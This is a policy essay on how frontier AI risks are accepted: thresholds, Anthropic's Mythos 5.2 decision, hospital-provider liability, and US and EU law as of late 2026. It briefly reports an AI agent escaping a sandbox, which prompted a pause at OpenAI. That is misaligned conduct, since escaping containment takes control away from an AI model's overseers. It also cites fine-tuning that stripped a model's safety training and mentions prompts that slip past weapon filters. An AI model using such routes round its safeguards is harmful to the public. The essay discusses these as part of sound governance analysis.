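If the safeguards stop 99.5% of the groups, the added risk falls to 1 in 1,000. The model is just as capable in both cases, so a capability threshold alone doesn't distinguish them. Whether the company may release the model then depends on how good the safeguards have to be. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI because the framework's sections on safeguards generally didn't address how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

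The calculation also shows the weakness of a risk threshold. Testers can estimate how often safeguards fail against the attacks they have thought of, but nobody knows whether 20 groups will try, or two, or 200. A company that wanted a lower total could simply assume fewer groups. Risk thresholds and capability thresholds work best together. A company could first decide how much risk it would tolerate, then use rough estimates like these to work out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of capability.

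Companies have partly moved in this direction. Anthropic's policy now requires its Risk Reports to assess the risk left after mitigations, both for each danger and overall, and to explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. No capability threshold would have registered that change, because it reflected a change in Anthropic's confidence in how its models behave. But the policy sets no limit on acceptable risk.

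Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This definition sets a threshold for severity but doesn't specify what probability of such an event is acceptable.

### What the EU's code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the formal risk acceptance of older industries. A company that signs it must write down acceptance criteria for each systemic risk it identifies. These are normally measurable tiers based on capabilities, and the company may add estimates of risk. It then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If not, it must add mitigations, restrict the model or withhold it, then assess the risk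 again.

Signatories must also assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, including responsibility for overseeing it, managing it and checking the work. This resembles the British system of duty holders, except that the company chooses the people and the criteria. As under Article 9 of the AI Act, the company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company meets the code and also serves as the safety framework that California law requires. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but a reader needs both to know what OpenAI has promised.

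The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Following the code is one way to show that they do, and a company that refuses to sign must show it some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to challenge a company's decision, but the company doesn't need its consent before a release.

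### One decision: Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is for everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The question was whether Mythos 5.2 had also crossed a higher threshold, for new weapons that could be as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only in the hundreds.

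Crossing this threshold would not have blocked the release. At that level, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share its findings with policymakers. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to argue convincingly that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. But it does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't.

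*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the main evidence. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to complete research tasks with the model's help, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

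The evidence on the other side was that no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited only superficially relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of which technical details mattered.

This supports the decision, since the threshold concerns a specialist's judgement. But some of the teams' difficulties came from the software and tools around the model, and a determined group could build better ones. The participants' statements are also weak evidence about what they could have done alone, because nobody made them try.

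Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves frontier model releases and shares the final say on the risk assessment with the CEO. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called its conclusion that the model fell short of the relevant threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold.

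The threshold had changed in May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic considered the new wording a clarification. The new definition is more precise and therefore easier to test, but the threshold also looks harder to cross. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers sounds closer to the old description than to the new one, which describes a model that replaces a world-leading specialist.

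Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but asks what result would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that these exercises would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that the decision depended mostly on human-run exercises in which the model failed to show expert judgement. Such a conclusion holds only until a model, or a user with a better method, overcomes the failure, which could happen quickly.

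Anthropic says in its policy that it does not fix the tests in advance because AI changes too fast for the company to specify them in detail. That is a fair reason not to specify particular tests, but a less convincing one for not writing down, before an exercise begins, what feasibility score would change the decision. Medical device makers also develop new products, and they have to set their criteria before they see the results.

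### A threshold the company did cross

The same system card led to a sharper dispute about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for this is numerical and requires progress in AI capabilities to double, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 had not met it. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

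The two figures measure different things. Research can go twice as fast without capabilities improving twice as fast, for instance if computing power is the bottleneck, and the policy makes this distinction explicitly. Anthropic also said in July 2026 that the threshold doesn't count as crossed when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. METR's estimate is therefore a reason for concern, but it can't show whether the model met the threshold as written.

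On 10 November, a day after the system card's date, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the filing relied on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, while the card assessed a single model. Both can be true, but the difference affects whether Anthropic must get an outside review. It must get one when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A report covering only models like Mythos 5.2 would not trigger that rule, even though the company as a whole had announced that it was past the threshold.

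### Independence and dissent

Unlike Joan Pike and the Osprey's managers, the CEO has the power to stop a release and to pay for better safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, three weeks after Mythos 5.2 came out, so that safety and security could keep up. But a CEO also answers for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, which for now is mostly voluntary.

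Anthropic has several checks on its two signatories. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and their comments go to the board and the trust along with the decision, so directors can see which objections the CEO rejected. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. This avoids part of the problem in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors.

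These checks are weaker for ordinary releases. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1, though outside evaluators contributed. The company's yearly outside audit examines whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. A channel for reporting breaches is little help to an employee who thinks the officer followed every rule but still misjudged the risk.

Accounts differ even on who prepares the evidence at OpenAI. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each danger report to its head of safety. Either arrangement could work. Specialists inside a product team may know more about the model but may find it harder to give bad news to the colleagues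 who built it.

Outside graders have given all of these companies low marks. In July 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. That month the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded their safety practices more broadly and gave Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C− and Meta D. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its marks are a poor guide to the current one. Both sets of marks also measure what companies publish and promise more than how well they make decisions.

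How a company treats dissent is harder to grade. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches. It also promises not to use contract terms that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Whether staff trust these promises matters more than the wording, but outsiders can't easily find out.

An outside evaluator depends on employees to point out what the official evidence leaves out, but a company also needs to protect its secrets, some of which people could use to cause harm. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help, especially if someone other than the managers responsible for the release decided whether an employee had broken the rules.

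## How do AI providers and deployers divide residual risk?

A company that accepts the risk of releasing a general-purpose model knows little about what its customers will build. Suppose a hospital builds an advice tool on such a model. Patients type questions at home, and the tool answers using the hospital's leaflets and the patient's own record. The provider, which developed the model, knows how it trained and tested the model but has never seen how the hospital works. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, and it knows its patients but can't inspect the model.

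| Hazard | Who could reduce it | Who could judge what remains | Who should accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool tells a patient the wrong dose | Mostly the hospital | The hospital, if it hears about changes to the model | The hospital |
| Patients' records leak | The hospital in its own systems, the provider on its servers | Each for its own systems | Each for its own systems; the hospital also decides whether to send records to the provider at all |
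| Someone uses the tool to get help with a weapon | Mostly the provider | The provider | Not the hospital |

To reduce the risk of a wrong dose, the hospital could make the tool copy doses from the pharmacy's table instead of composing them. The hospital also knows how many of its patients have kidney disease and need less of some drugs. But it would struggle to notice if the model got worse. If the model gets 1 in 1,000 dose questions wrong and an update doubles that rate, 3,000 test questions should produce about six errors instead of three. An unchanged model would still make six or more errors about 8% of the time by chance, so the hospital needs the provider to announce updates.

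A hospital that uses an AI tool needs two entries in its hazard log for leaked patient records, one for the tool and one for the provider's servers. Ordinary software can restrict the tool to the logged-in patient's record, and the hospital can test that restriction. It can't test the provider's servers, so for those it has to rely on audits and promises.

The hospital can block questions unrelated to health, but it cannot tell which questions about viruses are dangerous. The provider can look for suspicious patterns across all its customers. The victims of a weapon could also be anywhere, and they have not authorised the hospital to accept a risk for them. The hospital's main job is to leave the provider's safeguards on. For example, if its research laboratory had approved access to a model with looser safeguards, the hospital should not connect the public tool to that model.

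### Conditions that travel with a component

The car industry calls a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind a "safety element out of context". Under ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the industry's standard for electronic safety, the supplier writes down its assumptions about the car. A chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. The carmaker checks each assumption against the car's design. If the car has no such circuit, the carmaker must add one, find another chip or show that the car is safe without it.

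The railways' safety-related application conditions, which a supplier can't close until the operator accepts responsibility for them, do the same job.

Under England's paired standards for health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160, both the developer and the adopter assess the risk (NHS England, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*). Health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively. According to NHS England, changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers. A hospital that builds its own tool on a provider's AI model is both developer and adopter, so the provider has no obvious place in the scheme.

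AI providers pass on some conditions, mostly in their terms. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Users of its separate healthcare product must verify its output and exercise independent professional judgement about the patient. The hospital's tool would break that condition as soon as it was in use, because patients would read the answers at home with no professional present. A carmaker would have to find and resolve such a mismatch, but a customer who agrees to standard terms might never notice it.

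The comparison with cars is limited because a chip maker at least knows that its chip will go into a car, while a model provider can't list its assumptions for every possible use. The provider could still list the assumptions behind its own safety claims, such as which filters stay on, how old the users are and which version it tested.

### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer that uses the system. One organisation can have several of these roles. The table applies the European Commission's *Article 25* and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) to the hospital.

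| What the hospital does | Its role |
|---|---|
| Buys a finished high-risk tool and uses it as instructed | Deployer |
| Builds its own tool on another company's model | Provider of the system, and its deployer |
| Puts its own name on a high-risk tool, or substantially modifies one | Provider of that system |
| Changes the purpose of a general chatbot so that it becomes high-risk | Provider of that system |
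| Retrains a model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original | Normally the provider of a new model |
| Builds on a model whose developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU | Provider of the model as well as the system |

Few hospitals will come near the one-third threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so for the same model, a hospital would need about a third as much data as the original developer used to reach the threshold. If the developer used 10 trillion words and the hospital has 100 million, the hospital would need about 33,000 times more data.

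However, the amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to the risk. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. The Commission's test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission could therefore treat such a change as creating a new model, but a hospital that made the change and checked only the figure would conclude that it had no new duties.

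### What information has to pass down

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of those models. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, number of parameters and the kinds of data used to train it. The list doesn't include test results, known failures or hazards. A provider could supply everything on it without telling a hospital how often the model gets drug doses wrong, though the provider might then fail the broader requirement in Article 53.

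The July 2026 amendments added a more useful list of the original provider's duties to anyone who turns its AI system into a high-risk one. The provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

A general statement that a service isn't meant for treatment may not be clear enough. A separate rule requires suppliers to high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that suppliers should be able to avoid this duty by ruling out high-risk use, but not if they market their product for such uses or have knowingly accepted them. That seems right for both rules, because a company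 that sells to hospitals shouldn't be able to disclaim medical use in the same contract.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system's provider about that system. This would suit large suppliers, and Apple and Microsoft gave input to the paper, but it addresses a real practical problem. The hospital may buy access through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. If its tool searches the web, it may use services whose owners don't know that a hospital depends on them. Schnurr proposes that each company get information from its own suppliers and pass it along. That is workable, but a warning then has to get through every company in the chain.

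Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must also monitor them, tell the provider about risks, stop using a system that may be dangerous even when used as instructed, and report serious incidents immediately. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Schnurr points out that a company that uses a model over the internet typically can't see the supplier's logs, so the hospital might know that the tool gave a wrong dose but not why.

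Most of the EU AI Act's division of responsibility has yet to take effect, since its high-risk duties won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. Those devices could include a tool that recommends doses. The Act's model documentation rules already apply, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that the Commission also promised guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain.

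### What a contract transfers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which a customer can accept just by starting to use the service, make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. The customer must also warn its own users to check factual claims. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs are accurate. With few exceptions, the terms cap each side's liability to the other at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. The cap doesn't apply to Anthropic's promise to defend customers against claims that their use infringes intellectual property, but Anthropic makes no similar promise about injuries.

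Suppose the hospital pays Anthropic €50,000 a year, and a court orders the hospital to pay €3 million to a patient disabled by a wrong dose. Even if Anthropic had broken the contract, the hospital could normally recover at most €50,000 from it, less than 2% of the loss.

There is a reasonable case for such terms. A provider that charges a fraction of a cent per answer can't price in the risks of every hospital, bank and factory that might use it, while each customer can insure against its own. The terms also leave the decision about doses to the hospital, which should be the one to make it. But they also transfer to the hospital the cost of the provider's mistakes, which the hospital can neither see nor prevent, so the provider loses little money if it makes them.

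OpenAI's terms take a better approach, but only to intellectual property claims, which the company promises to cover unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A provider could extend this approach to injuries by offering to share their cost with customers that kept its safeguards on and met its written conditions. This would give customers a financial reason to read the conditions and the provider a financial reason to make them clear.

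### Claims from people who never signed

A contract between the provider and the hospital doesn't bind the patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract term can remove that right. The patient could therefore sue the model's provider if the model was defective. The cap on liability could matter a great deal when the hospital and the provider then argue over who ultimately pays.

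American courts have begun to consider the same question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The judge also let claims proceed against Google, as the alleged maker of the underlying model, a component of the product. The case shows that a model supplier can face such a claim, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court decided whether Google was liable.

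Following industry custom may not protect a company either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a hospital that skipped a cheap check on doses couldn't defend itself by showing that other hospitals skipped it too.

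For weapons, Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear law, under which an operator remains liable for harm done by outsiders if its security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise stay responsible when others misuse their models. This fits the hospital example well because the provider controls most of the safeguards. The principle is harder to apply to AI than to a nuclear plant, where inspectors can check a fence and a guard rota, because nobody has settled what adequate security means for a model that millions of people are supposed to use. Even for nuclear plants, American law caps liability at roughly the insurance available, which might not cover the worst accidents.

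### When each side relies on the other

Suppose the model would produce 50 wrong doses a year, and the provider and the hospital could each add a check that catches 90% of them. With one check, five a year would reach patients. With both, an average of one would reach patients every two years, if the checks miss errors independently. But neither may add a check, because the provider assumes that any hospital will check doses and the hospital assumes that a leading model has medical safeguards. All 50 would then reach patients, and the provider and the hospital could each still record the hazard as controlled.

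The gap can also appear later. For example, the model might at first refuse to discuss doses of dangerous drugs, and the hospital might close a hazard entry because of those refusals. If customers then complain that the model is too cautious, the provider might relax it, reasoning that medical customers have their own checks. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised to notify customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. A model that answers more questions has arguably gained functionality, so such a promise might not lead to a warning.

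The railway rule would prevent much of this. If the hospital's entry relies on a measure taken by the provider, the entry should stay open until a named person at the provider confirms the measure and agrees to give notice before changing it. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get that, but it can at least test the finished tool with its own safeguards switched off one at a time, to find out which of them are preventing the hazard. If it often finds that none of them are, because the model itself refused, the hospital is relying on something it doesn't control.

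### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run a copy. If the hospital runs its own copy, patients' records need never leave the building. The model also changes only when the hospital changes it, so the hospital's tests stay valid for longer. Engineers can also examine the model more closely than they could over the internet.

In exchange, the hospital has to run its own filters, watch for misuse and find out about newly discovered faults, all of which the provider would otherwise do. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it may not know who has the old one and can't make them replace it. The hospital may also start with less information, because the AI Act exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation rules. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable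 ones.

The weapon hazard changes more when a developer publishes the model's weights. A provider that runs its own model can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model after finding a problem. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. The developer can reopen the hazard in its log, but it cannot add a mitigation to the copies. A developer that publishes weights therefore accepts the risk from every later use, including uses that depend on prompting methods and tools that don't exist yet.

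That is a reason to demand stronger evidence before releasing the weights of a model that might help with mass-casualty weapons, but it is a weak objection to publishing a small model that summarises hospital leaflets, because the worst likely failures affect the hospital's own patients and the hospital can stop using the model.

### Sharing the record

The hospital and the provider could close many of these gaps by sharing part of the hazard log. Schnurr suggests that suppliers tell system builders what risks they have identified, what they have done about them and how much they have tested. Suppliers would announce updates without being asked, because customers can't ask about changes they don't know of. Customers would request more information when they had a specific need, such as investigating an incident.

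Schnurr also proposes that suppliers pass on reports of incidents from other systems that use the same model. If 200 hospitals use it and a particular fault appears at each about once every two years, there would be about two cases a week across all of them, but a single hospital would probably treat its one case as a fluke.

An industry database could collect such incidents, as in aviation and cybersecurity. This is still a proposal, and existing AI incident databases rely largely on reports from users. Companies would have to agree on a common format and find ways to protect trade secrets without breaking competition law. Hospitals would have to remove patients' details, and they might hesitate to report errors that could be used against them in court.

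Some entries are too dangerous to share with every customer. A list of questions that get past a model's weapon filters, for example, would help an attacker more than a hospital. Schnurr suggests that suppliers take such information to a regulator or a trusted third party, which could check the safeguards and tell customers whether they are adequate. The AI Act doesn't yet provide for either arrangement, and the hospital would have to trust the checker's judgment.

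## Who could hold authority to accept AI risks?

A hospital and its model provider can divide the risk of a wrong dose because the people exposed to it are the hospital's patients. Neither can accept the risk of a weapon, or of a model escaping human control, on behalf of everyone who might be killed. Earlier cases suggest five tests for anyone who might accept such a risk: how well they understand it, whether they can stop the activity, whether they must answer for the decision, how little they would gain from it, and what standing they have with the people exposed. The ratings below are rough judgements.

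| Candidate | Knowledge | Power to stop | Answers to | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | High | Yes | Board, investors, courts | Low | Low |
| Company board | Medium | Yes | Shareholders, courts | Low to medium | Low |
| Independent auditors | Medium, with good access | Only if a law gives it to them | Clients, courts | Depends on who pays | Low |
| Insurers | Low for new risks | Indirect, by refusing cover | Their owners | Medium | Low |
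| National regulator | Medium | If a statute grants it | Legislature, courts | Fairly high | Medium, at home only |
| Elected government | Low without advisers | Yes, at home | Voters | Mixed | High, at home only |
| International body | Low at first | Only what states allow | Member states | Mixed | Broad but indirect |

Executives have the best information and can act within hours. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The main objection to leaving the decision with executives is that their company bears the loss from stopping, while other people get most of the safety. British military duty holders are the nearest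 precedent, but they answer to a minister.

A board can dismiss the chief executive, and its independent directors may care less than executives do about a single launch. However, directors learn about a model mainly from the executives they are supposed to check. Large American banks must have a board risk committee led by an independent director. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee and still collapsed in 2023.

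Auditors can compare several developers and have no model of their own to sell. They can judge whether the evidence supports a company's claim, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk the public should bear. Similarly, a financial auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts, but the directors remain responsible for them. After Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, Congress created a body in 2002 to inspect auditors.

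Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk and lose customers if they overestimate it. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, had to pay when the boilers it insured exploded, so it had a reason to inspect them. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, and one explosion could not bankrupt the company. Suppose an AI accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm, and a policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million, so the premium would reflect about a hundredth of the expected harm.

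A specialist regulator can employ people to examine models full-time, and courts can review its decisions. The closest working example is Britain's nuclear regulator, which can withhold consent at a hold point. But it has had decades to learn about reactors, while an AI regulator might have weeks to examine a model that its developer only partly understands.

Elected governments could hold this authority, because deciding who should bear a risk for whose benefit is partly a political question. American spaceflight offers a precedent. Under a 2019 presidential memorandum, the head of the sponsoring agency can authorise most government launches of nuclear material, but the President must authorise the most dangerous ones. These include launches with at least a 1 in a million chance of an accident that gives a member of the public a very high dose of radiation. But politicians may want an AI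 model for the economy or the armed forces, or may use approvals to reward friends. An American president also answers to only about 4% of the people whom a global catastrophe would threaten.

An international body could represent more of the people exposed to AI risks. The World Health Organization (WHO) already reviews and approves research on live smallpox virus, which member states have agreed to keep in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian. This arrangement requires only two governments to cooperate and covers only a few freezers, yet in 2014 American staff found forgotten vials in a building outside those laboratories. AI models are much easier to copy than virus samples, and many more companies want to build them.

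### The law in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out this law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, it requires frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

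None of these duties gives an official the power to approve or block a release. The public can learn from a framework, a report or an audit what risk a company has accepted, but the company remains the acceptance authority.

The federal position is less clear. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which removed public access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

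The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank criticises the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main concern is that a president could secretly favour one company over another, or demand changes to what a model says.

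Only selected companies would see the details of the review, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce to disclose its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Sam Liccardo, 2026). In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators argued that a rigorous and predictable review ultimately needs a statute.

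The government has shown that it can stop a release, and it answers to voters. But without published criteria, voters can't tell whether the government accepted a small risk or a large one, or why.

The administration has also relied on promises. In September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Trump calling the accord "morally binding". The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline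 for finishing their work.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would give the government formal power to block dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
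| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Forbidden until the government approves it | Allowed if the model meets federal standards, but the Commerce Secretary can block it |
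| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A law's default when the regulator does nothing is important, because an overworked office would delay safe models under the MONITOR Act but might let dangerous ones through under the FRONTIER Act.

The MONITOR Act dates from 3 December, when Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) but has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the July text, notes that the bill would have GAO report every year on whether AI auditors are still independent of the industry. Gujarat's experience with pollution auditors suggests that their independence is worth checking.

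The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors set out their plans in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before even the developer's own staff use them, which matters because a model can escape or help to build its successor without ever going on sale. The bill would also make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions that affect outsiders, so the company would remain responsible even after government approval.

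Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest bill but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026. At that rate, it would release about seven more in 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but it would help only if someone recognised the emergency in time.

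Developers are also trying to influence the outcome. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### People who were never asked

In defence, a user representative can speak for the troops who will fly in an aircraft. In medicine, a patient can usually refuse a device. But an AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used a model and who live in countries with no influence over its developer.

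In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how unlikely a harm must be before imposing that risk on someone no longer violates their rights. If every risk counts, nobody may drive past a pedestrian, but if tiny risks don't count, a company could impose a 1 in a million chance of death on each of 8 billion people without asking any of them, which would mean 8,000 expected deaths.

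Another philosopher, Sven Ove Hansson, proposed a solution in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians put up with risk from traffic, and in return they get ambulances, deliveries and the chance to drive. AI might pass this test if its benefits reach the people it endangers. Cheaper medicines for everyone would count much more than higher profits for a few firms.

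Supporters of rapid AI development can reply that all large technologies impose risk on people who never agreed to it. For example, aircraft can crash into houses, and dams can flood towns. If everyone had to consent to a technology, a single person could have blocked the use of electricity.

This reply refutes the demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that companies should decide. Legislatures set rules for aircraft and dams, and people who object can vote, sue or campaign. Survivors of a dam failure can also change the rules, which might not be possible after the worst AI accidents. Where individual consent is impossible, it seems more important that the people exposed to the risk have some influence over whoever decides.

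Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes account of this in *Reducing risks, protecting people* by treating "societal concern" separately from the risk to any one person. Societal concern arises when an accident could kill many people at once or shake confidence in the institutions meant to protect the public. Under HSE's guideline, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial activity is intolerable if its estimated chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

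HSE did not write this for global catastrophes. But if the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed a million people would be:

(1/5,000) × (50/1,000,000) = 1 in 100 million a year

No developer could currently show that a frontier model meets such a limit. Dividing the risk among 8 billion people would hide the problem, because each person's share of a 1 in 100 million chance of a million deaths is tiny.

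### When nobody can estimate the probability

A limit of 1 in 100 million is of little use if informed people's estimates range from negligible to 1 in 10. An AI scheme could instead use severity to decide who can accept a risk, much as the American military standard uses it to set the work required on software. A hazard that could kill millions would go to the highest authority even if the developer thought it very unlikely.

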